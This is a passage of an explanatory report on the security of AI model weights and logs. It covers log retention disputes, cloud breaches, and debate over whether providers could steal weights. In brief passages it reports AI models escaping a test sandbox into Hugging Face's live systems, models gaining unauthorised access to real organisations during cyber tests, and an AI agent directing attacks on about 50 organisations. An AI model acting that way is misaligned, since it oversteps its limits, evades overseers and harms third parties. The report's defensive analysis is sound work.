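A log is new data that a system writes as it runs, unlike a backup, which copies existing data. Three kinds of log matter for AI models. Prompt logs record what customers typed and what the model answered. Technical logs record errors, timings and hardware use, and include the crash dumps left by failed machines. Security logs record who logged in, what they opened and which keys they used. Only crash dumps are likely to contain any of the weights, but all three kinds of log can help an intruder reach something else.

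Logs are also much easier to carry off than weights. A million conversations of 10,000 tokens each, at roughly four bytes of text per token, come to

10⁶ × 10⁴ × 4 bytes = 4 × 10¹⁰ bytes = 40 gigabytes.

Over a connection limited to 1 Mbit/s, copying a one-terabyte model would take 93 days, but copying all of those logs would take less than four. A thief who only wants a password needs just one line. Transfer limits therefore do little to protect logs, which must be protected mainly by permissions and encryption.

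### Prompts and answers

Anyone who reads a model's logs can directly see what customers gave it, which may include source code, a draft contract or a patient's notes. Donald McFarlane of the security company Xcape, quoted by Global Security Mag, adds that thousands of mundane exchanges can together reveal something very sensitive about a company.

Prompt logs can also contain credentials. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, may open a configuration file containing a database password, which then becomes part of the recorded conversation. Someone who finds the password there can try it on the database, which neither the developer nor the provider runs. Logs of criminal use may also contain stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations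 in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A full record of those sessions would presumably include the credentials.

A rival with enough of the model's logged answers could use them to train a weaker model to imitate it. Normally the rival would have to buy those answers through accounts that the developer can monitor and close, but a stolen log supplies them without any queries. Logs that include the model's reasoning are worth more because they show how it reached each answer. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, so this is a smaller loss than theft of the weights.

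The developer's own prompts may be the most sensitive material in these logs. Its researchers use models to write training code and plan experiments, so logs of their conversations can contain unpublished methods. If those models run on rented machines, the provider may be storing the logs.

### Technical logs and crash dumps

Engineers generally try to keep prompts out of technical logs, but an error message may print the request that caused the error, and a debugging setting left on by mistake may print every request. Even without any conversations, the log of a training run can list the number of chips, the size of each batch of data and the rate at which the model improved. A competitor could learn a fair amount from these details. An intruder might be more interested in the file paths, which show where the checkpoints are.

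Many companies also send technical logs to outside monitoring services. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a beta feature that lets customers export technical records of their use of Claude to a service they choose. The exported records are then subject to that service's retention and access rules instead of Anthropic's, and such services have had breaches.

A crash dump is more dangerous than an ordinary technical log because it copies memory, where data is readable. A dump from a machine running a model could contain customers' prompts, login tokens and some or all of the weights. It could also contain the data key, which would decrypt every other copy encrypted with that key. Engineers may send the dump to a hardware or software supplier for diagnosis. Developers can turn dumps off on machines that hold weights, but this makes faults harder to trace. On a managed model service,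 the provider makes that choice.

### Security logs

Someone who can read security logs learns what the defenders see. The logs show which accounts open the weights and when, and an intruder can use gaps in the logs to work out which systems aren't logged. A file that looks ordinary but triggers an alert whenever anyone opens it is probably a decoy. During a break-in, the intruder can also check whether anyone has noticed.

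Permission to change or delete these logs is more dangerous than permission to read them. Copying a disk full of weights normally leaves log entries for any permission changes, the copy itself, the use of the key and the transfer out. An intruder who switches logging off beforehand leaves none of these entries. If the intruder deletes them afterwards, an alert system that reads events as they arrive may already have raised an alert, but investigators will have much less evidence. Changing an entry can do more damage than deleting it, because an altered account name leads investigators to the wrong person.

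The developer might then never find out that its weights were stolen. If it knew, it could close the route the intruder used, replace its keys and warn its government and partners, though it couldn't get the weights back. Even if the log is only partly erased, the developer may have to assume that the intruder took everything.

Defenders can make tampering visible by linking each entry to the one before it. The logging system computes a fingerprint hᵢ for entry i from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

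hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is the hash function that computes the fingerprints. Altering one old entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. This isn't enough by itself, because an intruder with full control of the log can recompute the whole chain, or cut off the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still consistent. The system has to send its latest fingerprint every few minutes to a place that the intruder can't write to. Even then, the fingerprints only prove that someone changed the log. To recover the missing entries, the developer needs a second copy under a different administrator, and that copy also needs protecting from readers. None of this helps with an entry that the provider never made or never passed on.

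### Who keeps the prompts on a managed service

For Anthropic's Claude models, what can be reached through a provider's logs depends on how the customer buys access. AWS offers the models through two services. Anthropic says that it holds customers' data on Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS holds it on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud also offers an Anthropic-managed version and a Google-managed one.

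| How the customer gets Claude | Who holds stored prompts | Whose staff may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic, or through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | As above |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | As above |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Depends on Google's terms |
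| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS's reviewers; Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts |

Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's AI platform on Azure. When a bank uses Claude there, Anthropic is responsible for keeping the logs, even though Microsoft sends the bill.

How long prompts stay in storage depends on the model. Anthropic doesn't keep conversations from its programming interface (API) by default, except for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it calls "Covered Models". Their prompts and answers must be stored for 30 days on every platform, unless Anthropic authorises an exception. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and its staff may read what the scans flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days. It shares none of this with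 either developer, which is good for customers' privacy but leaves the developer relying on AWS to notice misuse of its model.

Bedrock's retention setting applies to one region at a time, and a region that nobody has configured follows the model's default. One Bedrock interface also lets customers ask for a response not to be stored, but AWS warns that it may still keep the data for safety review, in which case the customer can't retrieve it. The setting that guarantees zero retention makes Bedrock refuse any request to a model that requires storage.

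Anthropic's own zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover large batches of requests, which Anthropic stores for 29 days, or uploaded files, which stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Customers with zero retention can still use these features through the API, so an engineer can create a stored copy without noticing. Under any arrangement, Anthropic may keep the text of a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it.

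### The dispute over 30 days of logs

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule on 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A person might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over weeks of harmless-looking questions. A filter that examines each request and then discards it can't connect the requests. Stolen accounts are hard to detect for a similar reason, since a thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time.

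To limit the new risk to customers, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the stored conversations. It records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change or suppress. This is the right defence against a dishonest reviewer, but customers mostly have to trust that Anthropic does what it says.

The rule caused particular trouble on Bedrock, whose customers were used to AWS keeping their data away from model developers. In June, AWS required anyone who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to agree to share data with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that this ended Bedrock's neutrality, and quoted AWS's warning that the data would leave its security boundary. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke all access to both models, citing a US export control directive. By late October, Fable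 was back on Bedrock under different terms, with AWS storing and reviewing the prompts itself. The old sharing setting still exists but no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

Large customers also objected outside Bedrock, according to a September report by The Information based on unnamed sources (summarized by Reuters and carried by NDTV). Palantir, whose software gives its own clients access to AI models, wanted a guarantee of zero retention that Anthropic could never withdraw. Nvidia kept Anthropic's models away from its more sensitive work, and Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, barred staff from using the commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

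Some of the criticism went beyond stored logs. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies in July that AI developers could absorb their know-how. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on business customers' data without permission. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the warning, because it was offering isolated cloud environments to worried customers.

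The practical problems with adding a new holder of sensitive data seem a stronger objection than the fear of secret training. A regulated company may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and audit the new holder. Its rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, however careful Anthropic's reviewers are.

Some security practitioners thought the reaction was overblown. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that companies already keep logs of their databases and email, and that anyone with data too sensitive to be logged this way could run an open model on their own machines. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs said developers could hardly build adequate safeguards without keeping logs for some time.

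Anthropic's case for keeping some history is convincing, but its case for keeping 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues for a "meaningful period" without showing that it has to be a month. Anthropic also gave no figure in its September announcement for the misuse it catches only because of stored logs. OpenAI, by contrast, reaffirmed in August that eligible business customers could use its most advanced models with zero retention, and previewed its own system for safety checks on stored data.

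### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced on 1 September a compromise it had designed with more than 100 companies. The 30-day log would still exist, but customers could keep it in their own cloud storage and control its encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. On Bedrock, that exemption runs to 31 December 2026. Anthropic evidently thought it could do without the 30-day history for these customers for up to four months, which suggests that it considered them low-risk or the logs less than essential.

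A public beta opened on 23 November. The service running the model reads each customer's prompt and answers as usual. An encrypted record then goes to the customer's storage, and the service deletes its temporary copy. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic software run by the cloud service would occasionally scan the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If a scan finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives an alert called a Safety Case. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversations.

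The service still has to read each prompt to answer it, and the monitoring program has to decrypt the records to scan them, so the customer's key can't be entirely out of the service's reach. Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock and on Google's own version, the cloud provider runs these safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's environment. The promise that no employee of Anthropic or the provider can read the conversations therefore depends on how the two companies have built and configured that software. Anthropic says its separate feature for customer-managed keys records every use of the key in the customer's cloud audit log. Similar records here would let a customer spot a use of the key that didn't match a scan.

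Sources seem to conflict on whether the customer's own staff can read the records. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the records may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Anthropic may want to keep the reasoning from anyone who could use it to train a rival model. But Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* says that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back. Both could be true if the team takes the transcript's identification number from the Safety Case and looks up the conversation in its own records. The customer would then need a second, readable log, with all the risks of the first.

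The Safety Case lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. Customers can feed it into their normal security monitoring. An intruder who reached it would learn which activity had attracted attention, much as they would from any other security log.

In the beta, the new storage is an account with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, although Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes it as customers' own servers. A cloud provider therefore still holds the copy, but the customer now sets the permissions and can control the key. Customers have to choose customer-owned storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so a company in the scheme may not have all three. On Anthropic's own platform, the scheme doesn't cover uploaded files, batch results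 or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. Microsoft Foundry doesn't support the scheme yet.

Moving the log also shifts some of the security work to the customer, which has to assign staff to review alerts. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might be able to delete the records or block the key before a scan takes place. This is a realistic risk, since stolen credentials are one of the things the scans look for. The alert to Anthropic helps if the customer ignores its own alert or is itself misusing the model, but Anthropic would still have to ask the customer for the evidence.

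### When a court overrides deletion

A court can order a company to keep logs that it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The order suspended this for most consumer accounts and ordinary API customers. OpenAI objected that it had promised its users otherwise, but this did not get the order lifted.

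The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already saved. While the duty lasted, someone who broke into its storage could have found conversations that users believed had been deleted.

According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. Never storing a log therefore has an advantage over storing it and deleting it on time. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards loses part of that advantage, because a court could order the customer to keep the 30-day record for longer. The customer would at least receive the order directly and could argue against it.

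## Has anyone got at data or models through a provider's systems?

Yes, people have done so several times since 2023, but they mostly reached email, backups and customer records. In one case, contractors used a powerful model without permission, and in another, researchers found that they could have reached private models on a hosting site. None of the incidents below is a confirmed theft of weights from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

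### The stolen Microsoft signing key

When a user logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who has that key can make valid tokens for the accounts it covers.

In 2023, an espionage group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email that Microsoft hosted for its customers. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry members. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators believe it is affiliated with the Chinese government. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The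 group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because standard logs went back only 30 days.

The group was making its own tokens, and Microsoft's mail system accepted it as a valid user. The victims' own login rules were unlikely to stop this, because passwords and identity checks apply before the provider issues a token.

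The State Department noticed first, when its security team saw unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a rule the department had written to monitor mailbox access raised several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft hadn't detected the theft of its key, and only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims. Microsoft shut the group out by the end of June.

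Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but Microsoft delayed this and the key still worked. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mail as well.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key. In September 2023 it published the one it thought most probable, that the group had found the key in a crash dump during a 2021 break-in to its corporate network. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct its public account until March 2024. The case therefore doesn't prove that crash dumps leak keys, although the risk is real for other reasons. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, and nobody had ruled out the theft of other keys.

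The Board describes access to mailboxes, not to the storage where a developer would keep weights. Encrypting a stored checkpoint before upload, with a key kept outside Microsoft, would have kept it unreadable. This is awkward for email because the mail service has to search and display it. The Board also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and called the intrusion preventable. The intrusion is strong evidence that one provider's failure can expose many customers at once, but weaker evidence about how often providers fail.

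### Microsoft's exposed backups

In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz told Microsoft that a link published by Microsoft's AI researchers was exposing private data in Azure storage. The link was meant to share some open-source image-recognition models, but according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, it opened the whole storage account. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

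The link had been public since July 2020. It was due to expire in October 2021, but that month somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. According to Microsoft (2023), the company's scanner had already found the link, but Microsoft had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

Microsoft owned both this data and the cloud that stored it, and its researchers could have prevented the exposure with ordinary care. A link can be limited to one file, made read-only and set to expire within an hour, as Microsoft now recommends. Wiz suggests keeping public data in a separate storage account, which would have kept the backups out of reach even if the link had been too broad.

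However, the mistake would have been hard for an administrator to spot. According to Wiz, the storage account still looked private, and Azure keeps no record when someone creates such a link. Recording the link's use requires logging on each storage account, which costs extra. The State Department had also needed a paid extra to see who was reading its mail, so in both cases a customer with the standard service would have been less likely to notice.

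Microsoft says the exposure put no customer data or other internal services at risk, while Wiz emphasises the passwords and keys in the backups. Neither describes anyone else using the link. The models were meant to be public, so downloading them would not have revealed secret weights. But the link also let anyone who had it overwrite files, and Wiz points out that an intruder could have added malicious code to models that other researchers would then download and run.

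### Private models on Hugging Face

Wiz came much closer to the weights in its next research on AI hosting, a 2024 test of Hugging Face that began with only an ordinary customer's access. Wiz reports that its researchers compromised the service that ran customers' models and could have reached other customers' models from there. In a separate service for hosting applications, they found that they could read and replace other customers' software.

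This was a demonstration. Wiz doesn't claim that it took anyone's model or that anyone else had found the flaws first. Wiz sells monitoring products, which Hugging Face later began using, so it had a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem. But Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the flaws, which makes the findings more credible.

A customer could have done little to prevent such an intrusion, because the host enforces the setting that makes a model private. Encrypting the file before upload would have protected a model that Hugging Face only stored, but not one that it ran. Wiz thinks other AI hosts face the same problem, since they run strangers' files on machines that many customers share. This is a judgement rather than a survey finding, but the problem seems to come more from the business of hosting AI models than from anything particular to Hugging Face.

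In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems behind the site (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

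"Production infrastructure" is too broad a term to show whether the models read private weights or datasets in Hugging Face's storage. The incident is good evidence that an intruder can get into a major model host, but it isn't evidence that any customer's weights left the site. If the intruders did open a private model, its owner's approvals and transfer limits would not have stopped them.

### OpenAI's data at Mixpanel

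A company can hold sensitive data about a model's users without holding the model. Mixpanel, a web analytics company, collected data for OpenAI on visitors to OpenAI's developer platform. In November 2025 an intruder exported customer data from Mixpanel's systems. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account ID numbers, but contained no prompts, answers, passwords, access keys or payment details.

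Mixpanel says in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November, while OpenAI says Mixpanel learned of the intruder on 9 November. Neither company says how long the intruder had been in Mixpanel's systems. OpenAI did not receive the affected data until 25 November, and it told the public the next day. In December it corrected its notice to add that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users.

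OpenAI stressed that nobody had breached its own systems. Its security controls therefore couldn't help. It could still have limited the damage by sending Mixpanel less data, since a service can count page visits without names and email addresses. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

The loss was fairly small, but OpenAI warned that someone could use the data to write convincing phishing messages. A stolen login can lead to much more valuable data, so even the supplier with the least sensitive copy may be a useful starting point for an intruder.

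### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited the model to selected companies and considered it powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used the model regularly since then, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's environment.

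Fortune (2026) adds that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and that information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training, helped the group find the model. If that is right, a leak at one of the industry's suppliers made it easier for the group to reach a restricted model. But all three outlets rely on Bloomberg for the central facts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

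Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers what may be the same event. As The Next Web describes it, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had improperly obtained an access key and used it to run models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. It found that nobody had taken weights or accessed customers' data.

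Both accounts describe access to the same model, in the same month and through contractors, and their dates are consistent. Fortune reports that the group first got access earlier in April, and Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, so the group had used the model for three weeks at most by then.

The two accounts probably describe one event, but none of these sources confirms it, and some details differ. Bloomberg described a forum group with one contractor in it, whereas the risk report concerns several contractors. Fortune repeated on 23 April that the group still had access, which seems inconsistent with containment in 90 minutes. That inconsistency would be resolved if Bloomberg's enquiries were the outside tip, because the group could have had access when Bloomberg was reporting and lost it soon afterwards.

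Anthropic could cut off the access quickly, but it relied on someone else to report the problem, and its own monitoring of the contractors had a serious gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside vendors' workers rated and tested its models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

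Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many vendors had added to the risk by screening their workers poorly, but the missing filters and logs were Anthropic's own mistake, so bringing every supplier up to Anthropic's standard would not have fixed it.

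### Comparing the cases

| Case | What somebody reached | How long it lasted | Who raised the alarm | Could the owner's controls have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks for some mailboxes | The State Department, a customer | No, though its alert helped to end it |
| Microsoft's backups, 2020–2023 | Passwords, keys and internal messages | Almost three years | Wiz | Yes |
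| Hugging Face flaws, 2024 | The model-running service; potentially other customers' models | Not stated | Wiz | No, for models that the host ran |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Names, email addresses and account details | Not stated | Mixpanel | Only by sending less data |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | About two weeks | An outside tip | Partly; Anthropic could end the access but didn't spot it |
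| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Live systems; any private models uncertain | Three days | Hugging Face | Not on the host's systems |

The State Department is the only data owner in the table that detected the intrusion on its own. It had paid for better logs and written its own alert, and it investigated a warning that could easily have been another false alarm. Most owners learned of the problem from an outside researcher, the provider or a tip. A developer that relies on its own monitoring would probably learn late of an intrusion at a provider.

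In the incidents where the method of entry is publicly known, intruders exploited stolen credentials, excessive permissions or poor separation between customers. None of them needed to break encryption or used anything like the laboratory attacks on trusted execution environments. Providers' default encryption would have made little difference, because it doesn't stop anyone who appears to have permission.

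Of the six cases in the table, only the signing key and the two Hugging Face cases clearly involved weaknesses in a hosting company's own infrastructure. In the other three, Microsoft's researchers exposed their own backups, Mixpanel never hosted a model, and Anthropic's contractors misused a service.

They are also weak evidence of how likely an attack on frontier weights is. A mail service has to serve huge numbers of people from anywhere, while a developer can keep weights on a few machines, give only a handful of people access and watch for very large transfers. But the weights are a far more valuable target than most mailboxes, and Storm-0558 put years of work into attacking authentication systems. The Board notes that Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to a 2009 campaign that stole source code from technology companies, so a group like that might well take an interest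 in models.

### Why silence about stolen weights proves little

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the model keeps working and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Similarly, the theft of Microsoft's key may have happened in 2021, two years before anyone noticed the key being used, and investigators could not date the theft even after they knew about it. If a thief never used stolen weights where others could see, the developer might not get an alert like the one from the State Department.

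Logs may also expire before anyone looks at them. If logs are kept for 30 days, an investigator who starts in June can't see an intrusion that ended in April. On a managed model service, the developer may not have access to the relevant logs.

Developers have missed other serious incidents in their own records. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old transcripts. Anthropic concluded from the missing filters on its contractor platforms that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

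A company that discovers a theft may not announce it promptly, or at all, and a government that had stolen a model would have even less reason to disclose it. The Board found that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws in their systems when customers have nothing to fix. Microsoft left an explanation on its website for months after learning that it was wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance that a theft would come to light. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that a thief has taken a particular model's weights, and then hears nothing. If d is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, the revised probability is

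P(theft, given silence) = 0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9).

If nine in ten thefts become public (d = 0.9), the probability falls to about 1 per cent. If only one in four does (d = 0.25), it falls only slightly, to just under 8 per cent. Nobody can count the thefts that stay secret, so the starting figure and the values of d are illustrative.

The right value of d probably depends on the thief. Criminals would have to advertise a model to sell it, and a model posted online would attract attention within hours, so the lack of public reports is fairly good evidence against those kinds of theft. It is much weaker evidence against theft by the most capable attackers, because a state could run the model privately without advertising or posting it.

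## Can the provider itself read the weights, or be made to hand them over?

A provider owns the machines on which a model's weights are unencrypted, so it doesn't have to break in to read them. Large cloud providers have made it hard for any single employee to read a customer's data, but a provider acting with its executives' backing faces fewer obstacles. A court can also order a provider to hand over data it can read.

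### The accusation against Anthropic

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights of models that need its ASL-3 protections. The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorists and "corporate espionage teams". Habryka took the last group to include any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

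Anthropic had made an exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build novel attacks on unknown software flaws. Habryka didn't think the cloud companies fit this exception. A company that owns the data center doesn't need a novel attack, and if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, it would be hard to keep the total near ten.

He then argued that the weights sit in ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the many cloud regions where customers can use Claude, since Anthropic doesn't publish where its weights are. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings, or entry logs that the provider couldn't alter. He concluded that if a senior executive gave the order, an espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude, and he believed a competent team could get the weights out of its memory.

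He based this last step partly on a paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic itself. Most of what the paper recommends is not standard practice in data centres, and he took that as a sign that Anthropic's providers fell short of it. The recommendations don't establish what any particular data centre does. But Jain and colleagues also found that most inference runs without confidential computing, so his conclusion seems reasonable for a typical rack of machines.

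Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. He didn't call the company reckless, and he wasn't sure whether better security there would be good for the world. In a postscript he added, with little confidence, that Anthropic's new agreement to offer Claude through Microsoft made matters worse, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than the other two companies'. The Cyber Safety Review Board had criticised Microsoft's security the year before, but that criticism concerned the login systems for email, so it is little evidence about physical access to the data centres.

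### How likely is such a theft?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of this, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Assuming only a company with a capable team would try, his guesses imply that the second chance is about 12 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.5) if such a team exists.

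Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka on Twitter that the true figure was close to zero. He argued that stealing a customer's weights would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed anything it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

He also sketched a world in which the gamble might pay. Suppose that 30 per cent of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, that stolen weights make this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is

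0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03,

or 3 per cent of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.10 × L, where L is the share of its value that the company would lose if caught, so the theft pays only if L is below 30 per cent. That leaves out the executives' fear of prison, which doesn't appear in a share price. Habryka agreed that it wasn't a good bet at the time.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in Anthropic or agreed to, so theft of its weights would damage their own investment. But Google and Microsoft also build competing models, and investing in Anthropic doesn't entitle them to see the weights.

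### Anthropic's replies

Two people at Anthropic answered in the comments. One, deputy chief information security officer Jason Clinton, wrote that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including the clouds Habryka had named. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the policy's revision of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern.

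Those two answers are compatible, though the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic can apply the same controls in every cloud without expecting them to stop the people who run the cloud.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, said Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, and thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At the current level, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers would be enough to address that threat, and that a theft by Amazon would add little to the danger.

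That is a fair argument about which risks matter most, but it doesn't address the complaint about the wording, because Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would resist, whether or not they were likely to attack.

### Who counts as an insider?

The replies depended on the meaning of "insider". Anthropic based its definition of a sophisticated insider on access to "systems that process model weights" and didn't say whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

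Habryka had asked five to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and reported that they took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. The policy also covered partners' environments under a separate heading, which suggests that its drafters saw providers as a different group. Habryka also cited Claude and Gemini, but a chatbot's reading of a policy is weak evidence of what the drafters meant.

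Karnofsky pointed to a definition of "insider" from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which covers people with authorised access to an organisation's resources, not just its employees. He thought this a natural category because anyone with authorised access is hard to defend against, and a company already has reasons to keep such people few and well vetted. RAND's 2024 report on weights is unclear about whether insiders include people who aren't employees. One passage gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies there could be others, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

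The number of people involved depends heavily on the definition. Habryka and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100, but he thought Karnofsky's definition covered some 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky replied that most of the people covered would be inside Anthropic, because he had been thinking of those with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking colleagues, he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

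| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | How many people | Did Anthropic promise to resist a cloud executive who has no permission to open the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, and perhaps its contractors | 50 to 100, by Habryka's estimate | Yes |
| Anyone who can reach the machines | 2,000 to 3,000, by Habryka's estimate | No |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Not stated; mostly Anthropic's staff, according to Karnofsky | Yes |

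Karnofsky's clarification therefore revived the accusation, because it meant that Anthropic had after all promised to resist executives and data-centre managers who can get at the machines but have no authority to open the weights. Karnofsky accepted this. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such strong protection unlikely, and the exchange mostly ended there. By then they disagreed about how secure particular buildings were, which neither could demonstrate in public.

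Another commenter raised a problem with any broad exclusion. Criminal groups commonly get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that doesn't defend against people with access may not be well defended against criminals either. Anthropic's two-person approval for access to the weights should help if the stolen account has to go through it.

### The policy since February 2026

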